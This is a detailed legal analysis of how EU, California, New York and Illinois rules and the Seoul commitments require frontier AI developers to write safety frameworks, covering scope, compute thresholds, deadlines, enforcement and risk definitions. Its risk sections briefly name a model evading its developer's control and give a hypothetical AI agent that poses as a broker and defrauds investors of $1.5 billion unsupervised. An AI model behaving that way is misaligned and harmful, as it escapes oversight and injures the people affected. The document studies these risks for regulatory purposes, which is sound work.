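# Meeting several legal mandates with one frontier AI safety framework

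## Which rules ask a frontier developer for a safety framework?

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which a developer sets out how it looks for severe risks in its frontier models and what it does about the ones it finds. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of the day, which companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train with enormous amounts of computing power. The framework covers rare, large-scale risks, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon, enabling a major cyberattack or escaping its developer's control. A typical framework names the capabilities that would worry the developer and the tests that would detect them. It also commits the developer to safeguards, such as tighter security or a restricted release, once a model reaches a given level of capability.

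Companies wrote safety frameworks before any legislature asked for them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three began as voluntary policies, so each company chose the content, judged its own compliance and could rewrite the text when it liked. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) made the practice compulsory. Its opening findings describe frameworks as a best practice that the major developers had already set up for themselves, and give uneven reporting between developers as the reason to legislate. New York's legislators later put nearly the same finding into their own law.

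The relevant rules differ in legal force. The EU AI Act and the laws of California, New York and Illinois are binding on developers within their scope. The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but signing it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the AI Act, which applies whether or not the company signs. The Seoul commitments are public promises, and no authority can fine a company for breaking them.

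### Public promises

Voluntary commitments came before legal mandates. On 21 May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit hosted by South Korea and the United Kingdom, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, as well as Mistral AI from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu from China. Four more companies, including Nvidia, joined later.

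Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework was to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable unless the company reduced it. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the company promised not to develop or deploy the model at all. That promise goes further than the three state laws, none of which orders a developer to hold back a model because it is too dangerous. But nobody supervises the Seoul commitments and there is no penalty for breaking them, so a signatory that ignores them risks only its reputation.

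On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press (2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Like the Seoul commitments, the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

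### The EU: a law, and a code for showing compliance with it

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies directly in every member state. Its duties for general-purpose AI models began on 2 August 2025. Article 55 places the heaviest duties on providers of models with systemic risk, the EU's broad term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. They must evaluate their models, assess and mitigate the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models with adequate cybersecurity.

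The instruction to write a safety framework comes from the Code of Practice, not from Article 55. Independent experts drafted the Code of Practice, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the safety and security chapter (hereafter "the Code") deals with systemic risk, and its first commitment is to create a framework, implement it and keep it up to date. Signatories must also give the framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models.

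Article 55 of the AI Act lets a provider rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance until Europe adopts a formal technical standard. Signing alone does not prove compliance, because the provider must also do what the code describes. Signing also makes enforcement more predictable. The Commission has indicated that it will focus on whether signatories follow the Code, and the Act requires it to take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine.

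Most of the large Western developers signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Commission's August 2025 list of signatories includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, as well as smaller firms such as Aleph Alpha and Cohere. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has the same safety framework commitments as OpenAI but must find another way to demonstrate compliance on transparency and copyright.

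Meta signed no part of the Code of Practice. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, argued in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went well beyond the AI Act. A provider that does not rely on a code must still satisfy Article 55 through what the Act calls alternative adequate means, which the Commission assesses. In guidelines also issued in July 2025, the Commission suggested one way to do this, a gap analysis comparing the company's own measures with the Code point by point. It also warned that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, since the AI Office will know less about how they work. So Meta need not write a framework under the Code's headings, but it must be able to account for much the same matters and defend its substitute, which is arguably more work than signing.

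The Commission alone enforces these duties, through the AI Office. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This power took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties did.

### The three state laws

California acted first, with SB 53, which the governor approved on 29 September 2025. Counsel Stack's copy of the codified penalty section, *California § 22757.15* (2026), gives 1 January 2026 as the effective date. The law requires a safety framework from large frontier developers, which are those with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model above the law's training threshold. The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and summaries of risk assessments, but only the Attorney General can go to court for a penalty, of up to $1 million per violation.

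New York's RAISE Act took longer to settle. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 and signed the amendment that finalized it on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The whole article takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the official code page, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). Its supervisor is the new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), inside the state's Department of Financial Services. Here too, the Attorney General brings the cases. The amending bill on the New York State Senate's website sets a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

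Illinois became the third state to require a framework when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) highlights a requirement that the other two states lack. Every year, a large frontier developer must hire an independent third party to audit its compliance. The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security oversees the law with the Attorney General, who alone can sue for the main penalties. These penalties follow New York's scale, and failing to have the audit done is a violation.

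New York and Illinois also prohibit large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement identifies the company, its offices in the state, its main owners and three contact persons. It lasts two years in New York and one in Illinois, unless ownership of the model or the information in the statement changes sooner. Developers must also pay a share of the state's cost of administering the law. SB 53 does not require a disclosure statement.

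These penalties are small next to the EU's ceiling. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, 3% of turnover is $600 million, compared with $1 million for one violation in California. The state penalties apply per violation, and the penalty sections contain no rule for counting violations, so a long-running breach might cost more than the amount for a single violation. Those sections cover only large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model has some duties under all three laws, such as reporting incidents, but the penalty sections set no fine for neglecting them.

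### The duty to follow one's own framework

The state laws differ most from a voluntary policy in that they penalize a developer for not following the framework it has published. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, and makes failure to comply with that framework a violation that carries a penalty. The RAISE Act and SB 315 do the same.

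Suppose a developer's framework says an outside laboratory will test every new model for dangerous biological knowledge before release. If the developer releases a model without that test, it has violated its own framework, and the Attorney General can sue on that ground alone, even though SB 53 doesn't require that particular test.

All three laws also prohibit a large frontier developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about how it implements or complies with its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A company that skipped the outside test and then announced that it had followed its framework could therefore face two violations, one for skipping the test and one for the announcement.

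A weakness of this approach is that a developer that promises little has few commitments it could break. The laws also let a developer make material changes to its framework, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. An attorney general can readily police whether a developer follows its framework, but much less readily whether the framework is ambitious enough. Each law limits how far a company can exploit this by listing subjects that the framework must address and penalising a failure to publish a "compliant document". Attorneys general and the courts will have to decide how thin a framework can become before it stops being compliant. In the meantime, a developer has good reason to consider carefully which promises to put in its legal document and which to keep in a voluntary safety policy.

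The EU achieves a similar result indirectly. A signatory of the Code commits to implementing its framework. Departing from the framework weakens the signatory's evidence that it complies with the AI Act, but the Commission would have to find that it had infringed a duty under the Act before fining it.

### When each duty begins

Press summaries of Illinois's SB 315 are easy to misread because they tend to give a single date. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) both have it taking effect at the start of 2027 and mention its audits in the same sentence, with no later date for them. A reader of either would expect audits in 2027.

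The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the disclosure statement is due from that day. The duty to write, publish and follow a framework begins on 1 January 2028. The audit duty begins on that date or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the same dates for the framework and audit duties and a 2027 start for the whistleblower protections.

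The Act sets no later start date for transparency reports, incident reports and the regular summaries of risk from internal use, so these requirements begin when the law takes effect in January 2027. Throughout 2027, a large developer's transparency report must summarise the assessments it made under its framework, although Illinois does not require it to have a framework until 2028. In practice, the framework it already publishes for California should serve for this purpose. The Act also sets no 2028 start date for the penalty for breaking one's own framework. The natural reading is that the penalty starts in 2028, along with the duty to have a framework, but a lawyer could argue that it applies from 2027 to a framework published for California.

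| Date | Regime | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 21 May 2024 | Seoul commitments | Sixteen companies promise to publish a safety framework |
| February 2025 | Seoul commitments | Deadline for publication, at the Paris summit |
| 2 August 2025 | EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose AI models begin |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 | Law takes effect, including the framework duty |
| 2 August 2026 | EU AI Act | Commission's enforcement powers, including fines, begin |
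| 10 November 2026 | RAISE Act | Registration portal opens |
| 1 January 2027 | RAISE Act | Law takes effect, including the framework duty; registration deadline |
| 1 January 2027 | SB 315 | Law takes effect: disclosure statements, transparency reports, incident reports, whistleblower protections |
| 1 January 2027 | SB 53 | First annual state report on incidents due |
| 2 August 2027 | EU AI Act | Models on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply |
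| 1 January 2028 | SB 315 | Framework and annual audit duties begin |
| 1 January 2028 | RAISE Act | DIGIT's first annual report due |

### Enforcement by December 2026

Only the EU and California could punish a developer before the end of 2026. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model for itself, and require a provider to reduce a serious systemic risk. If necessary, it can restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal. Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to make them comply. This extra time matters less as newer models replace them.

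California's Attorney General has had the power to sue since 1 January 2026. Outsiders have had little information for judging how the law works, because incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services are exempt from the state's public records law. The Office's first anonymised summary is due on 1 January 2027. State attorneys general have not waited for frontier laws to sue AI companies. According to Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026), many states have sued over harmful chatbot conversations, and a few have filed or are considering cases about AI agents that broke into other people's websites. Those cases have generally relied on ordinary consumer protection law, which applies to a developer whatever its safety framework contains.

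In September, New York named Marc Gilman as deputy director for the RAISE Act, the first full-time hire at DIGIT, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026). The registration portal opened on 10 November. The Department of Financial Services requires large frontier developers that operate in New York to register there by 1 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The state can act against companies that fail to register, but a spokesperson would not explain how, according to The Paypers. Hochul also opened a research centre at Binghamton University, backed by $55 million in donations and capital. The centre will evaluate advanced systems independently and help DIGIT review the companies' frameworks. This could matter a good deal, because financial regulators don't normally employ people who can judge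 the quality of a test for biological risk.

On 17 November, a week after the portal opened, Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit, which will lead her office's enforcement of the RAISE Act. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) reports that the unit sits in her Economic Justice Division, alongside work on privacy and online fraud, and that her office has encouraged complaints from whistleblowers in the AI industry. According to Legal 500, it appears to be the first state enforcement team devoted solely to AI. In late November, five weeks before the law was due to take effect, the unit was still recruiting its lawyers.

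## Which developers and models does each regime cover?

Whether the EU AI Act and the three state laws cover a model depends mainly on how much computation went into training it, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). The EU threshold is 10^25 FLOP, and the state threshold is 10^26. For a conventional language model, a common estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 440 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data therefore takes about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU threshold but below the state threshold. The Seoul commitments have no computation threshold.

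In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do, but prefers it because companies can estimate it fairly easily. The regimes differ in how they treat models that are more or less capable than their compute suggests.

### A presumption in the EU

The EU AI Act's heavier duties apply to general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 51, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have them.

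A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that a model will cross it. Companies allocate computing power well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run begins. If the estimate exceeds 10^25, the notice is due then, possibly months before the model exists. If the estimate is lower, the provider must keep tracking how much computation the training uses.

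The provider can argue in its notice that the model is an exception. It bears the burden of proof, and its best evidence is usually actual or forecast benchmark results showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced models. The Commission will not accept good safeguards as a reason to exempt a highly capable model. The duties continue until the Commission tells the provider that it accepts the argument. After that, the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

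The comparison with "the most advanced models" changes as the field advances, and the Commission also considers how far a model exceeds the threshold. The case for exempting a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP should therefore be stronger now than in 2025.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as covered if it finds that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It may do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The provider must then wait at least six months before requesting a reassessment, and must give new reasons. The Commission may change the threshold through secondary legislation.

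### A fixed line and a revenue tier in the states

The states set a fixed compute threshold. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) covers any foundation model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A developer cannot gain an exemption by showing that its model has weak capabilities, and officials cannot extend coverage to a smaller model that proves dangerous. Illinois and New York adopted the same definition, though New York did so only in its March 2026 amendment, which Mondaq notes aligned its thresholds with California's.

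A fixed threshold is easier to apply than the EU's test, but it can go out of date as developers learn to get more capability from less compute. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions. It must consider whether a company can tell in advance that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can check. Outsiders mostly can't check at present because SB 53 does not require a developer to disclose its compute total, whereas a provider notifying the Commission must give the figure and explain how it arrived at it.

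Anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 FLOP is a frontier developer and must publish a basic transparency report when deploying the model, report critical safety incidents and avoid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. California and Illinois add whistleblower protections.

The duty to write a safety framework, and most of the other substantial duties, fall only on large frontier developers. The $500 million test applies to the combined gross revenue of the developer and its affiliates in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is any company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controlling owner. A frontier developer with $20 million in sales therefore counts as large if a retailer with $10 billion in revenue controls it. A minority investor's revenue doesn't count unless the investor has control. Revenue counts whether or not it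 comes from AI or from customers in the state.

Because the revenue test uses the previous year's figure, a start-up whose revenue first passes $500 million during 2026 becomes a large frontier developer only in January 2027. The EU has no equivalent revenue test, so a provider with modest sales and a very large model has all the systemic risk duties from the start.

### Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other people's models

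Developers now do a good deal of training after the first large run, both by fine-tuning the model on selected examples and by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. The state laws add this later compute to the original run. If a developer uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP on the first run and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model exceeds the threshold.

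The EU count is cumulative as well. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of the large pre-training run, including changes after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle. A provider whose model is below 10^25 FLOP must therefore track the total for as long as it keeps developing the model.

The rules are less clear when one company modifies another's model. California and New York define a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. The natural reading is that a company must do that much computation itself, so a bank that fine-tunes someone else's 2 × 10^26 FLOP model is not a frontier developer. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) likewise excludes companies that only use, host or build applications on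 other developers' models, but National Law Review advises that fine-tuning and material modifications need closer assessment.

The caution is reasonable, because the compute count includes "the original training run" and the laws don't specify whether that covers a run by another company. If it does, anyone who lightly fine-tunes a large open model could become a frontier developer, which would fit badly with SB 53's stated aim of not burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. But counting only a company's own compute leaves a gap. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and another adds 2 × 10^25, the finished model is above 10^26, yet neither company has used enough compute to qualify as a frontier developer.

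Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes its provider when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, that means more than 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure for a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. A company that exceeds the threshold when modifying a model with systemic risk takes on the systemic risk duties for the new version. The Commission expected few modifications to be this large in 2025 and wrote the rule mainly for future ones.

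The regimes differ in a similar way on distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. New York's original bill covered distilled models, but the final version left them out, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. A distilled model is now covered only if it reaches 10^26 FLOP on its own. The Commission, by contrast, mentions distillation as one reason for defining "model" broadly, so it may treat a provider's distilled version as a stage in the original model's lifecycle.

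### What connects a model to each jurisdiction

The EU duties apply to providers that place a model on the EU market, which means supplying it there for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Releasing a model through a chatbot, a mobile app, an API or a free download can count. The duties apply wherever the provider is based, but a provider outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU.

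A developer can also enter the EU market through a customer. If an American laboratory licenses its model to an American software company, and the software company sells a product containing it in France, the laboratory is normally the provider. But if the laboratory clearly and unequivocally excludes use in the EU, and the software company sells the product there anyway, the software company becomes the provider.

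New York's law applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, according to the State Senate's text. A company based elsewhere is covered if it offers its model to New Yorkers, and the words "in part" suggest that having a team of engineers in Manhattan could be enough. The law exempts academic research at accredited New York universities.

SB 53 has no clause like New York's, and its definitions cover any person who trains a frontier model but don't mention where the training or the customers are. MultiState suggests that New York's clause could help protect the RAISE Act from a challenge under the Dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that stops states from unduly burdening interstate trade. California's law might be more exposed to that challenge, although few of the leading American developers could bring it convincingly because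 their ties to the state are so strong. In Illinois, the duty to file a disclosure statement depends on a link to the state like the one in New York's clause.

### Internal models and models still in training

The state laws cover powerful models that a developer keeps for its own staff, whether for a few months before release or permanently. Under SB 53, the framework duty depends on training a frontier model. The framework must explain how the developer reviews risks before extensive internal use and how it manages a model that might get around oversight. A large developer must also send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

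The transparency report is the only requirement that doesn't apply until deployment. Deployment means making the model available to a third party, except when lending it to an outside laboratory mainly for evaluation. Publishing its weights for anyone to download counts as deployment because the definition includes access for copying and modification.

The EU approach to internal models is narrower. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. However, the Commission treats internal use as placing a model on the market when the use is essential for providing a product or service to others or affects the rights of people in the EU. The Act therefore probably covers a model that screens job applicants in Dublin, but not one that only helps researchers test ideas for the next model. It is less clear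 whether it covers a coding model that maintains the company's public chatbot, since the company would have to decide whether the chatbot could run without it.

Training brings duties in both systems. The EU duty to assess and reduce systemic risk covers a model's whole life from the start of the large pre-training run, if the model is headed for the EU market. California and New York count a company as a frontier developer once it begins a run for which it intends to use enough compute to qualify. The Illinois definition also includes companies that start training, but it omits the words about intention. A developer partway through its first large run could therefore argue that Illinois law doesn't yet cover it.

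### Four invented developers

The table applies these tests to four imaginary companies, each with one model, and assumes every duty is already in force. Developer D earns its revenue from another business.

| Developer | EU AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A.** 4 × 10^25 FLOP, $2 billion revenue, sold in the EU | Notification and systemic risk duties, unless the Commission grants an exemption | None | None | None |
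| **B.** 2 × 10^26 FLOP, $300 million revenue | Same as A, if B sells in the EU | Basic transparency report, incident reports, ban on misleading statements, whistleblower protections; no framework | As SB 53, without whistleblower protections | As SB 53 |
| **C.** 2 × 10^26 FLOP, $5 billion revenue, sold everywhere | Notification and systemic risk duties | Framework, full transparency report, internal-use summaries, and B's other duties | As SB 53, without whistleblower protections; also a disclosure statement | As SB 53; also a disclosure statement and annual audit |
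| **D.** As C, but only used internally | None for pure research; same as C if the internal use counts as placing on the market | As C, without the transparency report | As C, without the transparency report, if D develops or runs the model in New York | As C, without the transparency report; disclosure statement if D develops or runs the model in Illinois |

A has nearly seven times B's revenue but no duties under the state laws, because revenue matters only once a model has crossed 10^26 FLOP. A must write a framework if it signs the EU Code, and B must write one if it signs and sells in Europe. No state requires B to write a framework until its revenue for a calendar year has passed $500 million.

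CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by a Washington think tank, reaches the common conclusion that the EU regime covers more models than any state law. This is true of models on the market, but state laws have the wider reach for large models used only inside the company, such as D.

### Choosing a scope for the framework

A developer that operates in all these places has to define which models its framework covers. A single definition would need to include every general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP, including those the developer doesn't plan to release, and any smaller model that the Commission designates. The definition from any one law won't be enough, because the EU has the lower threshold and the states cover internal use more broadly.

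A single broad definition is simple for staff to follow, and a model doesn't change category when extra training takes it past 10^26 FLOP. But the company then makes promises about models that the states don't regulate. If it broke a promise about a 4 × 10^25 FLOP model, it could reply that the state laws require a framework only for larger models, but it would be arguing against its own published document. A cautious lawyer would therefore probably prefer not to extend the promises that far.

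The framework can avoid this problem by listing the models covered by each regime separately and applying only the relevant commitments to each model. The developer then has to keep the lists accurate as training continues, revenue grows and products enter new markets. National Law Review recommends a coverage memorandum for New York that records the developer's compute assumptions, affiliate revenue, links to the state and any exceptions. A developer using separate lists would need to keep a similar record for each jurisdiction and review it after every substantial round of training.

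The third option is to drop the compute criterion and cover any model whose capabilities could cause severe harm. This option best fits the purpose of a safety framework, and it would include a small but dangerous model that falls below every threshold. But it doesn't determine which models the law covers. A model above 10^26 FLOP remains subject to the state laws even if its developer finds it harmless, and only the Commission can lift the EU presumption. A developer also can't test the capabilities of a model it hasn't trained yet, while the EU notice may be due before training starts. A company that prefers a capability test therefore still has to count FLOP, and its framework must cover every model above the legal thresholds, even if some need little more than a first assessment.

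## Which harms must the framework address?

The state laws require a developer's framework to address "catastrophic risk", and the EU requires it to address "systemic risk". Both terms include the risk that a model helps someone build a biological weapon or escapes human control. Only the EU's term covers a campaign to manipulate voters. The states' definition names theft or extortion by a model acting alone, which the EU's does not.

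### Catastrophic risk in the state laws

The full definition appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the law. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

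- gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision
- evades the control of its developer or user

The definition in New York's amended law begins with the same words, according to an alert from the law firm Wiley. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the Illinois version "virtually identical" to the other two.

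SB 53 doesn't define "foreseeable" or "material". A developer can probably leave out a purely speculative danger, but once its own tests show a dangerous capability, it will struggle to call the danger unforeseeable. The model doesn't have to be the main cause of the harm. Its help can be a material contribution even if a terrorist group supplies the money, the laboratory and the intent.

The casualty figure appears to combine deaths and serious injuries, so an attack that killed 20 people and seriously injured 40 would exceed it. Property includes intangible property, so stolen trade secrets can count towards the $1 billion. Lost business less clearly counts. If a cyberattack closed a port for a week, a court might not regard the income the port failed to earn as property.

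The single-incident rule excludes a lot of harm that builds up gradually. Suppose a model's agents commit 200 separate frauds of $10 million each. The total is $2 billion, but no single fraud comes near the threshold. An attorney general could argue that a coordinated campaign is one incident, and SB 53 does not define "incident" in a way that would settle the argument.

The definition also excludes risks from lawful activity by the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model didn't materially contribute to the harm. The exclusion for information that is already public "in a substantially similar form" is the most likely to cause disputes. If a model only repeats a passage from a textbook, the resulting risk doesn't count. But a model may be most useful to an attacker when it gathers scattered facts, corrects mistakes and produces a working procedure.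 In that case, a developer would find it harder to show that the same help was available elsewhere. The developer can't cite a rival's chatbot as evidence, because the public source must be something other than a foundation model.

The yearly review by California's Department of Technology doesn't cover the definition of catastrophic risk, so no California official has a standing duty to check whether the listed harms or the figures are still right. In Illinois, the General Assembly's bill text requires the supervising agency's annual reports to include any updates it recommends to the Act. The first report is due by January 2029.

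### Systemic risk in the EU

The AI Act's definition, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, has no minimum number of deaths, no minimum loss and no single-incident rule. Instead, a systemic risk must meet these conditions:

- It is specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning those of the most advanced models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
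- It can spread at scale along the value chain, meaning the companies and users that build on a model.

Under this definition, many small harms can add up to a systemic risk. The 200 frauds could plausibly be one, provided they depended on capabilities that only the most advanced models have.

That proviso is the main limit on the EU concept. If older or weaker models pose a risk to the same degree, the risk isn't specific to high-impact capabilities. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code described this as the core of the definition. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the text of the Code, they urged the Commission to confirm that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier.

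The Act's preamble suggests a broader reading. The examples in the European Commission's *Recital 110* include major accidents, disinformation, harmful bias and threats to privacy, several of which can happen without a frontier model. But a recital only helps to interpret an article and can't override it. A developer would still have to ask whether its newest model makes, say, discrimination materially worse than existing models do.

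The Code settles part of this argument by specifying four systemic risks that signatories must always assess: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. For each one, a signatory must write scenarios, test the model and estimate the probability and severity of harm. It must also define measurable tiers of risk based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. For any other systemic risk, a signatory may use different criteria if tiers aren't suitable.

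Signatories must also look for other risks, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes in its summary of the Code. They list candidates from five types of risk: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code gives many examples, including public mental health, privacy, non-discrimination, the environment, concentration of power and child sexual abuse material. Signatories then examine the nature and sources of each candidate and keep those that are systemic.

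A signatory might, for example, list emotional dependence on chatbots as a risk to public mental health. It could reasonably drop that risk if tests suggested that users became just as dependent on much weaker models. If the new model's persuasive skill made the problem considerably worse for millions of users, the risk would probably stay on the list and need its own scenarios, tests and acceptance criteria. The Code also invokes the precautionary principle for risks that science can't yet fully assess, so thin evidence is a weaker reason to drop a candidate risk than under the states' "foreseeable and material" test.

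Short comparisons of the regimes tend to omit this search. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, lists only the four specified risks in its July 2026 summary of the laws, which makes the Code look more like the state laws than it is.

### Where the definitions differ

| Harm | State laws | The Code |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Expert-level help in creating or releasing a weapon | Enabling attacks or accidents, including by significantly lowering barriers for malicious actors |
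| Cyberattacks | Only those a model carries out without meaningful human oversight | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, whoever directs them |
| Loss of control | A model evades its developer's or user's control | Humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model |
| Murder, assault, extortion or theft by a model | Named, if there is no meaningful human oversight | Not named, though loss of control or the search for further risks may cover it |
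| Harmful manipulation | Not named | Strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers |
| Other harm to fundamental rights or society | Not named | Covered if the signatory identifies it as systemic |
| Minimum harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion, in one incident | No figure, but a significant impact on the EU market |

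The EU concept is broader on most rows, but a framework that covered only the Code's four specified risks could miss a harm that the state laws cover. For example, a trader might tell an AI agent to make money by any means and then stop watching it. The agent poses as a broker and cheats investors out of $1.5 billion. California would treat a foreseeable risk of this as catastrophic, because theft by false pretence is on its list and nobody supervised the agent. None of the Code's specified risks clearly fits. The agent hacked nothing and did what the trader asked, so nobody lost control of it, and the fraud might not target a large enough group to count as harmful manipulation. A signatory would have to find this risk through its wider search, probably under economic security.

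### An election campaign, a cyberattack and a pathogen

Suppose a political group uses a frontier model to send personal messages to five million voters before a national election in Europe. The messages come from invented neighbours and play on each voter's fears. Nobody is hurt and no property is lost, so the campaign involves no catastrophic risk under the state laws, which is consistent with their purpose. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's guide, contrasts SB 53's focus on catastrophic risk with more immediate problems such as bias, misinformation and privacy.

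Even physical harm might not bring the campaign within the state laws. If the messages set off riots in which 60 people died, the deaths would meet the casualty threshold. But the model would not have helped with a CBRN weapon, carried out a cyberattack or evaded control, and it would be hard to argue that it had committed murder while the group was directing it.

Under the Code, this campaign is close to a textbook case of harmful manipulation because it uses deception and personalised targeting on a large population and could undermine a democratic process. A signatory must assess the risk before releasing the model, but may find it acceptable if the model adds little to what earlier models could do. Methods for assessing this risk are still developing, and a taskforce of signatories has discussed how to identify manipulation scenarios, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting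 addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*.

The second case is a cyberattack that shuts down a payments company and causes $400 million in damage. That is below the states' $1 billion threshold, so the attack doesn't count as a catastrophe unless it also kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, perhaps by disabling hospitals. But the developer can't leave such attacks out of its framework for that reason. The definition covers what the model could foreseeably do, and a model that can cause $400 million in damage at one company could quite possibly cause more than $1 billion at a larger one.

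Human involvement is a bigger obstacle to coverage. If a criminal gang chooses the target, reviews the model's work and approves each step, the attack falls outside the states' cyberattack clause even if it causes $5 billion in damage. If the gang gives one instruction and leaves the model to run for a week, the clause probably applies. SB 53 doesn't define "meaningful" oversight, so cases between these extremes are open to argument. The law's opening findings mention "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking", which would include attacks with a human in charge, but the findings can't change the law's definition.

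The Code covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including those that humans direct, and sets no minimum amount of damage. An attack that stops a major payments company from operating would normally qualify, but a single forged invoice that causes a $400 million loss might not, because the crime requires little technical skill.

The definitions agree most closely on the deliberate release of a pathogen. Suppose someone with basic laboratory training uses a model to troubleshoot failed experiments, grows a dangerous virus and releases it in a railway station. The risk is catastrophic under the state laws if the model could give expert-level help and the virus could foreseeably kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, even if this release infects only a dozen. The Code covers the same risk without setting a casualty threshold. It may cover help below expert level too, because the model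 need only significantly lower the barriers to an attack.

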